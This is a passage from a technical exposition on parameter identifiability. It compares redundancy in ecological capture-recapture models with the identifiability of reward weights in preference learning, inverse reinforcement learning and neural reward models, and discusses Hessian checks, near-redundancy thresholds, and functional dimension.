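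This fails in environments where the agent must visit groups of states in a fixed order. For example, suppose the agent always alternates between two groups. Adding $c$ to every reward in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward in the other changes the total discounted reward by an amount that the agent's actions cannot affect.

### Variables the agent cannot influence

Some gaps remain no matter how many environments the analyst observes. An *exogenous variable* is a part of the state that changes by itself, such as the weather or the mood of the next customer. For example, a help-desk assistant's reward might be 3 points lower whenever the customer is angry, regardless of what the assistant does. If the assistant can't affect how angry customers are, that penalty never influences its choices, because it cancels out like the features of the prompt in the preference comparisons.

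Rolland and colleagues state that a reward with an exogenous variable is not identifiable, even up to a constant, from any number of agents. The reason is that any amount that depends only on the exogenous variable is a potential shaping in every environment, even if the variable behaves differently from one to the next. At least one number therefore stays free for each value the variable can take. (A reward that depends on the variable *and* the action, such as a bonus for apologising to angry customers, does affect choices and may be recoverable.)

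One example is a grid on which a randomly changing wind pushes the agent one extra step. Each new environment with a different wind distribution reduced the ambiguity in the reward, up to the fourth. Further environments made no difference, and the reward was still not determined.

The other example is a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, which is exogenous. Two versions of the firm face different amounts of random variation in productivity. With 400 states, the rank would have to be 799, but it is 552, which leaves 248 free directions. At least 39 of these are easy to recognise. Rewards that depend only on productivity account for 20, and potentials that depend only on capital account for another 19, because investment changes capital in the same way in both environments.

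The next test restricts the reward to three features: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation, and its investment. The matrix now also has a column for each feature, making 803 columns in total, and its rank is 803, so all three weights can be separated. The constant is no longer free, because no weighting of these features gives the same reward everywhere.

The model's own equations suggest caution about that result. If $k$ is this year's capital, $\delta$ the rate of depreciation and $a$ the rate of investment, next year's capital is $(1-\delta)k + ak$. A potential proportional to capital changes the reward by a multiple of

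$$k - \gamma\left[(1-\delta)k + ak\right] = \left(\frac{1}{1-\delta} - \gamma\right)(1-\delta)k \;-\; \gamma\,ak.$$

This is a weighted sum of the capital and investment features, so the firm's behaviour should not separate their weights. For example, with 10% depreciation and a discount factor of 0.9, weights of $(1, 1, -1)$ on sales, capital and investment predict the same behaviour as $(1, 1.21, -1.9)$. The random variation in productivity does not enter this equation, so changing it cannot separate the weights. The rank of 803 must come from something that violates the equation, most likely the rounding of capital to 20 levels. If so, the apparent separation comes from the grid rather than the economics, and a finer grid would probably bring the model closer to redundancy.

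### The missing link to ecology

Rolland and colleagues do not cite the ecological work on parameter redundancy, and neither do Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour in their 2023 and 2026 papers. The two fields seem to have reached the same linear algebra separately. The 2026 paper contains a version of the ecologists' criterion for estimable combinations. It proves that the vectors the Hessian can produce are exactly those orthogonal to its null vectors, which means that a weighted sum $c \cdot w$ is estimable exactly when $c$ is orthogonal to every null vector.

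When the rank is deficient, however, ecologists routinely list what the data can still determine, and that step would be useful here. Taken at face value, the investment model's equations give the null vector $(0, 0.21, -0.9)$ for 10% depreciation and a discount factor of 0.9. The firm's behaviour therefore determines the weight on sales and the combination $0.9\,w_{\text{capital}} + 0.21\,w_{\text{investment}}$, which is about 0.69 for both of the weightings above.

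## Checking curvature numerically, and telling zero from nearly zero

The investment model passed the rank test, but probably only because the calculation rounded capital to 20 levels. Rank is a whole number, so a barely curved direction adds as much to it as a strongly curved one. Computers also round their results, which turns exact zeros into small numbers. An analyst therefore has to judge whether a small number should be zero and, if not, whether the data can be used to estimate anything useful in that direction.

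### When the Hessian can be trusted

Many analysts start from the Hessian because fitting software computes it anyway. The loss (here the negative log-likelihood) depends on the parameters only through the exhaustive summary $\kappa$, so differentiating it twice gives two terms:

$$H = D\,M\,D^{\top} + \sum_i g_i\,\nabla^2\kappa_i.$$

Here $g_i$ and $M$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of $\kappa$. If we average over the data sets the model would generate at these parameter values, the $g_i$ become zero and the first term becomes the Fisher information. The Fisher information therefore has the same null vectors as $D$. A Hessian computed from one data set also contains the second term, which depends on how far the predictions are from the data. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026)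 splits the Hessian in the same way for least-squares fitting.

At a best fit inside the permitted range, the Hessian of a redundant model has the right null vectors because the likelihood is exactly constant along the ridge, but elsewhere it may not. For example, the last group of dippers had 98 birds, released in 1986, and observers saw 52 of them the next year. The chance of seeing a bird is the product of survival $\phi_6$ and detection $p_7$. With both at their best-fit value of 0.728, the Hessian's eigenvalues (its curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions) are 418 and 0. With both at 0.8, they are 663 and −47. A program that stopped there and counted the non-zero eigenvalues would report that both parameters were estimable.

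This happens because the ridge is curved. If the ridge is straight, with the same null vector everywhere, the Hessian has that null vector at every setting and for any data. For reward weights, the ridge is straight when the temperature is known, both in preference comparisons and, by the theorem on feature advantages, in sequential tasks. An unknown temperature multiplies the weights and makes the ridge curve.

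### The dipper Hessian

Gimenez and colleagues computed the full 12 × 12 Hessian for the dippers at the best fit. Its smallest eigenvalue was 0.0000036, the next was 0.94 and the largest was 20.7. The second is about 260,000 times the first, so the first is easily read as zero. That gives a rank of 11, which agrees with the symbolic test. The eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue has entries of −0.707 for $\phi_6$ and 0.707 for $p_7$, and the other ten entries are smaller than $10^{-14}$.

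The two entries have the same size only because the software happened to stop where both estimates were 0.728. At the equally good estimates of 0.59 and 0.9, the entries would be 0.55 and −0.84 on the probability scale.

### Four faults of the Hessian check

Most programs approximate second derivatives by *finite differences*. They move a parameter up and down by a small step $h$, compare the log-likelihoods and divide by $h^2$. The dipper log-likelihood is about −330, and a computer stores numbers of that size with an error of up to $3 \times 10^{-14}$. With a step of 0.0001, dividing by $h^2$ can inflate these errors to about 0.00001, which is larger than the dippers' smallest eigenvalue. A bigger step reduces the rounding error but makes the approximation cruder. The program M-SURGE reduces the problem by computing the first derivatives exactly. Gimenez and colleagues warn that another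 program, MARK, can miscount the estimable parameters.

Estimates on a boundary cause the opposite mistake. If the best estimate of a survival probability is exactly 1, the numerical Hessian may have a zero eigenvalue even though the data determine that probability well. One cause is that programs often fit the log-odds of a probability. The log-odds go to infinity as the probability approaches 1, and the likelihood flattens as they grow.

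No threshold for "zero" is right for every model. In the dipper model, the smallest eigenvalue is $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$ times the largest. One early rule treated this ratio as zero only if it was below $10^{-9}$ times the number of parameters, or $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ here, so it would have passed a model that ecologists know to be redundant. Replacing $10^{-9}$ with $10^{-6}$ correctly classifies the model as redundant.

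Thresholds for near redundancy vary just as much. *On near-redundancy and identifiability of parametric hazard regression models under censoring* (2023) uses Cole's rule, under which a model is near-redundant if the smallest eigenvalue is less than 0.001 of the largest. *Why fixing alpha in the NRTL model might be a bad idea* (2024) describes two other rules. One compares the smallest eigenvalue itself with 0.001. The other uses the *singular values* of the derivative matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of that matrix times its transpose, and requires the largest to be less than 1,000 times the smallest. This means the smallest eigenvalue must be more than $10^{-6}$ of the largest, a threshold a thousand times lower than Cole's.

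The choice of units also affects the ratio. Suppose length and detail vary independently and their weights have equal curvature. If the analyst records length in words instead of hundreds of words, the curvature for its weight rises by a factor of 10,000. The ratio falls to 0.0001, so the weights fail Cole's rule even though they are perfectly separable. *Experimental Collapse in Virophysics* (2026) therefore advises putting the parameters on comparable scales first. It notes that even then, the number of combinations that count as measurable depends on the noise, the sample size and the chosen threshold.

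Finally, a redundant model can look normal once fitted. In *The Problem with Parameter Redundancy*, Cole reports simulations in which up to half of the redundant models fitted without a prior check showed no obvious sign of trouble. Either rounding had made a matrix that should have no inverse numerically invertible, or the flat ridge had gone unnoticed, and the estimates could be biased.

### Profiles and simulated birds

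A *profile likelihood* avoids second derivatives. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots how well the model fits. For the dippers, the fit gets worse as soon as first-year survival moves away from its best value in either direction. For $p_7$, the plot is flat from 0.53 to 1. Below 0.53 the fit gets worse, because $\phi_6$ would have to exceed 1 to keep the product $\phi_6 p_7$ at 0.53. A flat stretch around the best fit shows redundancy even if the fit gets worse beyond it.

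Profiles also give confidence intervals. The usual 95% interval contains every value at which twice the log-likelihood is within 3.84 of its maximum. If the interval is unbounded on one side, the data do not limit the parameter in that direction. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) uses the width of this interval as its measure of uncertainty. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every point on the plot requires another fit. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) describes this as a problem for models with many parameters. A profile also covers only the parameter that the analyst chose to plot, so it works best when a Hessian or a derivative matrix has already shown which parameter may be unidentifiable.

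The large-sample simulation check uses artificial data instead. Gimenez and colleagues chose parameter values, supposed that observers released 10,000 birds a year, filled each cell with the number of birds the model predicts, and fitted the model to the result. With so much data and no sampling noise, the fit should recover any estimable parameter almost exactly. It recovered ten of the twelve, but estimated both $\phi_6$ and $p_7$ as 0.894. These two values were wrong, although their product, 0.8, matches the proportion of the last release seen again in the artificial data.

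The standard errors in that fit were misleading. The one for $p_7$ was 225, an obvious warning. The one for $\phi_6$ was 0.067, in line with the ten estimable parameters, so anyone who checked only the survival estimates would have trusted it. (Gimenez and colleagues caution that the program they used for this fit gives unreliable variances when a model is redundant.)

The simulation check finds only intrinsic redundancy, because the artificial data have no gaps. Its result also holds only for the chosen parameter values, so Gimenez and colleagues repeated the check with several sets and reached the same conclusion each time. To find extrinsic redundancy, an analyst can compare Hessians or profiles from the real data with those from the artificial data. A flat direction that appears only with the real data comes from a gap in them.

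The same check is easy to run on reward weights. We choose some reward weights, compute the probability $p$ of each choice, and enter each comparison twice, as a win with weight $p$ and as a loss with weight $1-p$. We then refit without a penalty from several starting points and see which of the chosen reward weights the fits recover.

### One-sided choices

In Li and Xu's formula, a comparison with choice probability $p$ adds curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at even odds. At log-odds of 7, where the preferred option is chosen 99.9% of the time, it is about 0.0009, so roughly 275 such comparisons add as much curvature as one at even odds.

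A design can therefore have full rank and still be nearly redundant. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and the true weights on accuracy, length and detail are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. An analyst collects 1,000 choices for each of three kinds of pair:

- one answer is a point more accurate and otherwise the same;
- one answer is a point longer and a point more detailed;
- one answer is a point longer and a point *less* detailed.

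The rank is 3, and the standard error of $w_L - w_D$ is 0.066, small enough to measure the true difference of 0.6.

If the longer answer in the third kind of pair were also 6.4 points more accurate, the rank would still be 3, but the log-odds for that pair would rise from 0.6 to 7 and the standard error would rise to 1.14. Matching the first design's precision would take about 300 times as many choices. Even 1.14 understates the uncertainty, because in about 40% of such data sets the favoured answer would win all 1,000 times and the estimate would be infinite. A profile would be more informative in that case, because it would show that the log-odds for this pair are at least 6.3, with no upper limit.

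In the second design, the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest is 0.004, so the design passes Cole's rule. The ratio compares directions with each other and doesn't change with the amount of data. With a million choices of each kind, the standard error would fall to 0.036, but the ratio would still be 0.004. The standard error or profile interval for a particular question shows whether the data can answer it.

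One-sided pairs are common when developers choose rejected answers that are plainly bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such data may teach a reward model broad habits of refusal or formatting but not subtle truthfulness. One-sided pairs also make some predictions sensitive to small errors. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers three options where the first beats the second 99% of the time and the second beats the third 2% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first should beat the third 67% of the time. If a fitted model estimates the first probability as 98% instead of 99%, that prediction drops to 50%.

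A model's form can also make it nearly redundant. Gimenez and colleagues cite work from 2001 showing that a full-rank model may perform badly if it is too close to a redundant special case. Similarly, in the hazard-regression study of survival times, when the data came from a curve close to a simpler family, the larger model met Cole's criterion for near redundancy, and its profiles were generally flat with several peaks. The reward models with a learned noise level have a similar weakness, since they gain an extra null vector when all the noise levels are equal.

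### Estimated dynamics and similar environments

Tests on sequential behaviour use the probabilities of moving between states, which analysts often have to estimate. Errors in these estimates tend to raise the rank. For example, if two identical environments involve some randomness, separate estimates of their dynamics will differ by chance. The matrix built from these estimates will almost always have the full rank of $2n-1$, as if the second environment had added information.

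Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which the rank can be trusted. Suppose that every estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, where the distance is the largest singular value of the difference. Let $\sigma$ be the second-smallest singular value of the matrix built from the estimates. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant shift.) The true matrix has rank $2n-1$ if

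$$\sigma > \epsilon\,\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The bound works because an error in a matrix cannot move any singular value by more than the largest singular value of the error, and the right-hand side is an upper limit on that.

With five actions and discount factors of 0.9, $\sigma$ has to exceed $2.85\,\epsilon$. A $\sigma$ below this bound is inconclusive. Reducing $\epsilon$ can take many samples. For 18 states, five actions and 95% confidence, Rolland and colleagues' sample-size formula gives about 490,000 samples for an $\epsilon$ of 0.05. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer samples will often be enough.

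Knowing the dynamics perfectly isn't enough if the behaviour comes from a finite sample. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and two actions. The agent gets a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes, so it chooses at random. In the second, the only effect is that one action in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount $\beta$.

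For any $\beta$ above zero the rank condition holds, so perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward up to a constant. But the *negative* of the true reward also predicts the behaviour in the first environment exactly, and in the second to within an error that shrinks with $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, as in the paper, the probability that the agent avoids the action that keeps it in state 0 is about 50.2%, and the negated reward predicts 49.8%. An observer would need roughly 200,000 choices in that state for the deviation from 50% to reach two standard errors.

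An analyst who chose the reversed reward would discover the mistake in a new environment where actions matter. There, an agent trained on that reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible performance, counting both the true reward and the bonus for varied actions. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10 at this discount factor.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. Each environment has its own set of potential shapings, which form a flat subspace in the space of rewards. The two subspaces always share the direction that adds a constant, so the first angle between them is zero. The second angle is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and its size measures how different the environments really are. If the recovered reward explains both agents to within an error $\hat\epsilon$, the worst loss in any new environment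 is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

When the angle $\theta_2$ is small, halving it makes this limit about four times larger. The limit also grows quickly as the agent becomes more consistent, for much the same reason that one-sided choices carry little information.

The paper tests this on a grid where wind pushes the agent north in one environment and east in the other. Stronger wind made the angle larger. As the angle grew, the recovered rewards were closer to the true reward and worked better in two new environments, one with a south wind and one with the actions rearranged. The theoretical limits are loose, and the paper calls them sufficient conditions for the worst case, so the angle is more useful for comparing possible pairs of environments than for predicting the size of the loss.

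### Beliefs and utilities in two language models

A study of language models shows both exact and near redundancy. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, models an agent that chooses between options with uncertain outcomes. The agent believes that option $r$ leads to outcome $k$ with probability $\psi_{rk}$ and assigns that outcome a utility $v_k$. It picks options with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha\eta_r}$, where

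$$\eta_r = \sum_k \psi_{rk}\,v_k.$$

The *sensitivity* $\alpha$ measures how closely choices follow expected utility, and it has the same role as the temperature factor $b$ in earlier examples. Helzner sets the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best outcome's to 1, which removes the trade-off between $\alpha$ and the scale of the utilities.

Beliefs and utilities are harder to separate. An agent that avoids an option may think a good outcome is unlikely, or may not value that outcome much. Helzner adds *risky* choices, in which the agent is told the probabilities. The agent's own beliefs don't affect these choices, so we can identify its utilities from them if the lotteries are varied enough. With three outcomes, the table of differences between lotteries must have rank 2. The table for Helzner's 15 lotteries has singular values of 1.08 and 0.67, so it has rank 2 and is not close to rank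 1.

Helzner compared 50 uncertain choices with a mixture of 25 uncertain and 25 risky ones in 100 simulated data sets. The mixture narrowed the 90% intervals for the utilities by only 0.8% (uncertainty range 0.6% to 1.2%) and left the typical error unchanged. It didn't detectably improve the estimate of $\alpha$, whereas doubling the uncertain choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in $\alpha$ by 27%.

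A rough calculation shows why the risky choices helped so little. At a sensitivity of 1, the middle of Helzner's assumed range, each risky choice adds at most 0.25 to the curvature for the unknown middle utility, so 25 add at most 6.25. The prior spreads that utility evenly between 0 and 1, which already gives a precision (one over the variance) of 12, so even ideal lotteries would have added only about half as much information as the prior.

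Helzner also ran the rank test on the beliefs, treating the utilities and $\alpha$ as known. In the simulated design, the beliefs had ten free parameters, and the Jacobian had rank 10 at all 20 settings tried. The poor belief estimates in this design came from too little data.

In the designs for real language models, by contrast, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, each chose which of several insurance claims to investigate and which of several urn gambles to take. Each task had a pool of 30 items. The language model wrote an assessment of each item, Helzner's software converted it into 32 numerical features, and the language model then chose between the assessed items. There were 64 free belief parameters for the claims and 96 for the gambles, but the rank was only 29 in both tasks. More choices among the same 30 items could never determine the beliefs.

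The sensitivity was much better determined. After about 300 choices per condition, the uncertainty about $\log\alpha$ was roughly a third of its prior value. Helzner used the sensitivity estimates to test whether choices follow expected utility less closely when the language model's *sampling temperature* is raised, which makes its text more random. The table gives the change in $\alpha$ per unit of sampling temperature.

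| Language model and task | Change in $\alpha$ | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, gambles | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gambles | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o's sensitivity fell in both tasks, but the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the claims study could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed a decline as large as GPT-4o's. The estimates also describe the whole procedure, including the written assessments and their conversion into features, so a fall in $\alpha$ could start at any stage that the sampling temperature affects.

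A standard calibration check did not detect the problem with beliefs and utilities. The analyst draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, refits the model and tests whether the intervals contain the true values as often as they should. All the parameters passed when Helzner checked them one at a time. A method that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass, so the check can validate the software without showing that the data contain any information about the parameters.

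### How priors and penalties hide flat directions

Helzner's belief parameters also have an exact redundancy, because certain shifts in them change no belief. The prior hides this by selecting one of the equivalent sets of parameters, as the fitting penalty did for the task-choice coefficients. *Foliar Uptake of Biocides* (2025) writes prior information as a matrix added to the Fisher information, and adding a positive definite matrix creates curvature in every flat direction.

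For 1,000 choices in which one answer is a point longer and a point more detailed, with log-odds of 1, the curvature for the two weights has eigenvalues of 393 and 0. A standard normal prior on each weight, or equivalently a penalty of half the sum of their squares, adds 1 to both eigenvalues, making them 394 and 1. Their ratio of 0.0025 passes Cole's rule.

An analyst should compare uncertainty before and after seeing the data along the null vectors, because comparing it for each weight separately doesn't expose the problem. The standard deviation of $w_L$ falls from 1 to 0.71, but only because the data give information about the sum $w_L + w_D$. The standard deviation of $w_L - w_D$ stays at 1.41.

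When parameters are confined to a range, a flat prior can produce estimates that look reasonable. Suppose unlimited data showed that the dippers' $\phi_6p_7$ was exactly 0.53, and the analyst had used uniform priors on both probabilities. The estimate of final-year survival would be 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.14, and more data would not change either number. Gimenez and colleagues note that Bayesian analyses of redundant models can give remarkably precise estimates, and that analysts who look only at posterior averages may never see the ridge.

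Refitting with different priors tests how much a result depends on the prior. Helzner refitted the language-model data with three other priors on $\alpha$, and GPT-4o's decline remained clear under all of them. If the split between length and detail changes whenever the prior does, the split comes from the prior.

### A numerical routine

1. **Scale the parameters and leave out the prior.** Divide each feature by its typical difference between options, so that a unit change in any weight has a comparable meaning. Compute the curvature from the data alone, without penalties.

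2. **Use exact derivatives.** Automatic differentiation, which most machine-learning software provides, avoids finite-difference error. Multiply each comparison's column of $D$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and by the square root of the number of times it occurs, then find the singular values of the result. Their squares are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information, but computing that matrix first loses accuracy. Pearce, Ipsen and colleagues, in *Robust Parameter Identifiability Analysis via Column Subset Selection*, give a matrix with the rows $(1,1)$, $(10^{-9},0)$ and $(0,10^{-9})$. It has rank 2, but multiplying it by its transpose produces entries of $1 + 10^{-18}$, which a computer rounds to 1, and the rank appears to be 1.

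3. **Inspect the whole spectrum.** *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) plots all the eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, next to a chart of which parameters contribute to each direction. A wide gap like the dippers' usually separates the zeros from the rest. If there is no gap but the analyst knows the relative error in the matrix, Pearce and colleagues suggest treating singular values below that error times the largest one as zero. A steady slope with no gap suggests near redundancy.

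4. **Repeat at several parameter settings.** *The underlying connections between identifiability, active subspaces, and parameter space dimension reduction* (2018) gives a model that predicts two quantities, $\theta_1 + \log(1+\theta_2)$ and $\theta_1+\theta_2$. When $\theta_2$ is 0.05 the two are almost the same, and the eigenvalues are 3.91 and 0.00058. When $\theta_2$ is 1.95, they are 2.96 and 0.15. For the rank, take the highest value found at any setting. For precision, rely on settings close to the fitted one.

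5. **Confirm each suspect direction with a profile.** Fix the combination in question, such as $w_L - w_D$, at a series of values and refit everything else without a penalty. A flat profile around the best fit confirms the redundancy. If the profile curves but the 95% interval runs from −1 to 2, the weights are separable in principle, and the data still don't show whether the system cares more about length or about detail.

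## Neural reward models with millions of parameters

The numerical routine assumes that an analyst chose the features and gave each one a weight. The reward models that developers use to train language models are usually neural networks, which learn their own features from the text and can have billions of parameters, none with a name like "length". Such a model still has a derivative matrix, but on any realistic data set the matrix's rank is far below the number of parameters. The tester therefore has to find out which parts of the rank deficiency matter.

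### More parameters than comparisons

Neural networks contain the same redundancy as the bird model. A *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A reward model with one such unit is

$$r(x) = v\,\max(0,\ u \cdot x),$$

where $x$ lists an answer's scores, $u$ holds the weights going into the unit and $v$ is the weight coming out. Doubling every entry of $u$ and halving $v$ leaves every reward unchanged. Only the products $v\,u_k$ affect the reward, just as only $\phi_2p_3$ affected the last year's sightings. The null vector is $(u, -v)$, and no comparison can remove it.

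The small size of the data set usually causes far more redundancy than this. Each comparison adds one column to the derivative matrix, the gradient of the first answer's reward minus the gradient of the second's, so with $n$ comparisons the rank cannot exceed $n$. (For networks in general, *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) gives the limit as the number of outputs times the number of inputs tested.) A model with a billion parameters and 50,000 comparisons therefore has at least 999,950,000 null directions, whatever the comparisons are about.

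### Which null directions matter

Some null directions change the parameters but not the reward. Rescaling a rectified unit is one example. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives another. It writes the reward as $\theta_D \cdot h + \theta_F \cdot h$ plus constants, where $h$ is a list of features. The weights $\theta_D$ are trained on all the preference pairs, and $\theta_F$ only on those the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. Since only the sum $\theta_D + \theta_F$ affects the reward, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change any answer.

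Other directions change the reward but not the choices, for example by adding 10 points to every answer to a cooking question.

The remaining directions change the reward on inputs that the data did not cover. Two parameter settings that differ along these directions give the same ranking for every recorded comparison but different rankings for some others. Only these directions affect what the system will prefer outside the data.

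Three ranks are enough to count them. Let $p$ be the number of parameters and $R_{\text{data}}$ the rank for the recorded comparisons. Let $R_{\text{choice}}$ be the highest rank that any set of possible comparisons can reach, and $R_{\text{reward}}$ the highest rank when the tester differentiates the rewards of single answers instead of differences between them. Then

$$p - R_{\text{data}} = \underbrace{(p - R_{\text{reward}})}_{\text{reward unchanged}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{reward}} - R_{\text{choice}})}_{\text{choices unchanged}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{choice}} - R_{\text{data}})}_{\text{not covered}}.$$

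A small network has one direction of each kind. Suppose the reward is

$$r = v\,\max(0,\ u_L \cdot \text{length} + u_D \cdot \text{detail}) + c \cdot \text{difficulty},$$

where difficulty is a property of the prompt, and the fitted values of $u_L$, $u_D$ and $v$ are 0.8, 0.2 and 1. All scores are positive, and in every recorded comparison the longer answer is also more detailed by the same amount.

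| What the tester differentiates | Rank | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded comparisons | 1 | 3 |
| The same, plus a padded answer against a compact one | 2 | 2 |
| Rewards of single answers to several prompts | 3 | 1 |

With the parameters in the order $u_L, u_D, v, c$, the direction $(0.8, 0.2, -1, 0)$ rescales the unit. The direction $(0,0,0,1)$ changes the weight on difficulty, which cancels in every comparison. The direction $(1,-1,0,0)$ shifts weight from detail to length, which affects only the comparison between the padded and compact answers.

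Nobody can list every possible comparison for a real network, so the tester can pick a pool of comparisons that matter, such as pairs from the setting where the system will work, and calculate the rank of the derivative matrix with and without them. The increase in rank is the number of independent ways the pool's outcomes can still vary when the data's outcomes are held fixed.

In a very large network, adding comparisons almost always raises the rank by as much as possible. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025) cites several proofs that the matrix has full rank with high probability if a network has enough spare parameters. Adding 1,000 new comparisons then raises the rank by 1,000, even if they are lightly reworded versions of old ones. The network may well predict the reworded pairs correctly, but that results from the training process and the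 initial parameters, and the exact rank doesn't measure their effect.

The count can also be wrong because it uses first derivatives at a single setting. Suppose one unit switches on only for answers of more than 2,000 words, and neither the data nor the pool contains any. All the derivatives for that unit are zero, so its parameters look harmless even though they could change the rewards for such long answers. The count also can't detect a distant setting that fits the data equally well but ranks unfamiliar answers differently. Some distant settings are harmless, such as those that swap two hidden units along with their weights, but others may not be.

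### Functional dimension

Mathematicians call the value of $R_{\text{reward}}$ near a given parameter setting the *functional dimension*. It is the largest rank that the Jacobian of the network's outputs reaches there over all finite sets of inputs. It counts the independent ways that small parameter changes can alter the function.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, found the maximum rank of the derivative matrix for nearly all fully connected ReLU networks. If the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units, the maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Each hidden unit lowers the maximum by exactly one because its weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. Earlier proofs covered networks whose layers never get wider and networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as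 the input.

The proof recovers the parameters from the places where the output bends. Each hidden unit switches on at a surface in input space. The surface of a unit in a later layer bends where it crosses the surface of a unit in an earlier layer, so the bends show the order of the layers. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which the surfaces of neighbouring layers all cross and every bend is visible in the output. The output function then determines every parameter, up to rescaling and reordering units within a layer. Small parameter changes preserve these properties, so such networks fill a whole region of parameter space.

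A reward model with 10 input features, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 11,301 parameters and 200 hidden units, so its functional dimension can reach 11,101. Fitting it to 5,000 comparisons leaves at least 6,301 null directions. If the fitted model reaches that maximum functional dimension, 200 of these directions rescale units, one adds a constant to every reward, and the remaining 6,100 or more are gaps in coverage. Most of the deficiency here comes from having too few comparisons, not from the network's design.

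A particular trained network may fall short of the maximum. Grillo and Montúfar show that in many architectures another region of parameter space has extra redundancy, even though no smaller version of the network could compute the same function. In their construction, two units in the last hidden layer are active for every input. Together they pass on only a linear function, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in the next layer. This adds two null directions beyond rescaling. The theorem requires at least two outputs, so it does not apply to a reward model with a single score, but the same mixing would also leave that score unchanged.

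Researchers don't yet know how much of parameter space each region occupies. The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, while reward models built on language models are transformers. Mathematicians have only begun to classify the symmetries of transformers.

### Where the classical theory fails

In the bird models, the rank was the same almost everywhere and dropped only at special values. Grigsby and colleagues show that ReLU networks behave differently, using a network with one input, two hidden units, a rectified output and seven parameters. With one pattern of positive and negative parameters, the output is level at first, then rises at one rate and later at another. Five numbers describe this function: the level, the two bends and the two slopes. Its functional dimension is therefore 5. With another pattern, the output is zero up to a single bend and then rises. Two numbers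 describe this function, so its functional dimension is 2. Each case depends only on the signs of the parameters, so neither is confined to special values.

The ecologists' hybrid method takes the largest rank from several random settings. For a neural network, that could give a rank of 5 when the fitted model's rank is 2, so the tester should use settings close to the fitted one. Grigsby and colleagues also found settings that compute the same function but have different functional dimensions. The rank therefore depends on which settings training reached, even when the reward function is the same.

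A ReLU has no derivative where its input is exactly zero, but the rank test can still be used on ReLU networks. Alexandr and Montúfar explain that, for a fixed set of inputs, the parameter space divides into regions according to which units are active on which inputs. Within each region the outputs are polynomials in the parameters, so the ordinary test works there. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, prove that the first-order count is correct near almost every parameter setting of a network with one output. The null directions there lie along a surface on which the outputs for those inputs stay constant.

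"Almost every" leaves out some important settings. Suppose the true reward needs one hidden unit and the network has two. The network can fit perfectly by setting the second unit's outgoing weight $v$ to zero, with any incoming weights $u$, or by setting $u$ to zero, with any $v$. When both are zero, all the derivatives with respect to the second unit's weights vanish. Such settings are unusual in parameter space as a whole, but they are among the best fits of a network that is larger than it needs to be.

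Standard errors and the usual ways of comparing models rely on the likelihood having a single rounded peak and on the Fisher information matrix being invertible. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model *regular* where this matrix is positive definite and *singular* elsewhere, and notes that networks of virtually any architecture are singular. A bird model with redundant parameters is also singular, but ecologists can make it regular by replacing $\phi_2$ and $p_3$ with their product. No smooth change of parameters can make a model regular where ridges in the likelihood cross.

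### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's theory of singular models measures how much of the parameter space fits almost as well as the best setting. Let $K(\theta)$ be the average amount by which the log-likelihood at $\theta$ falls short of the log-likelihood under the true distribution. The volume of parameter space where $K(\theta)$ is below a small tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*.

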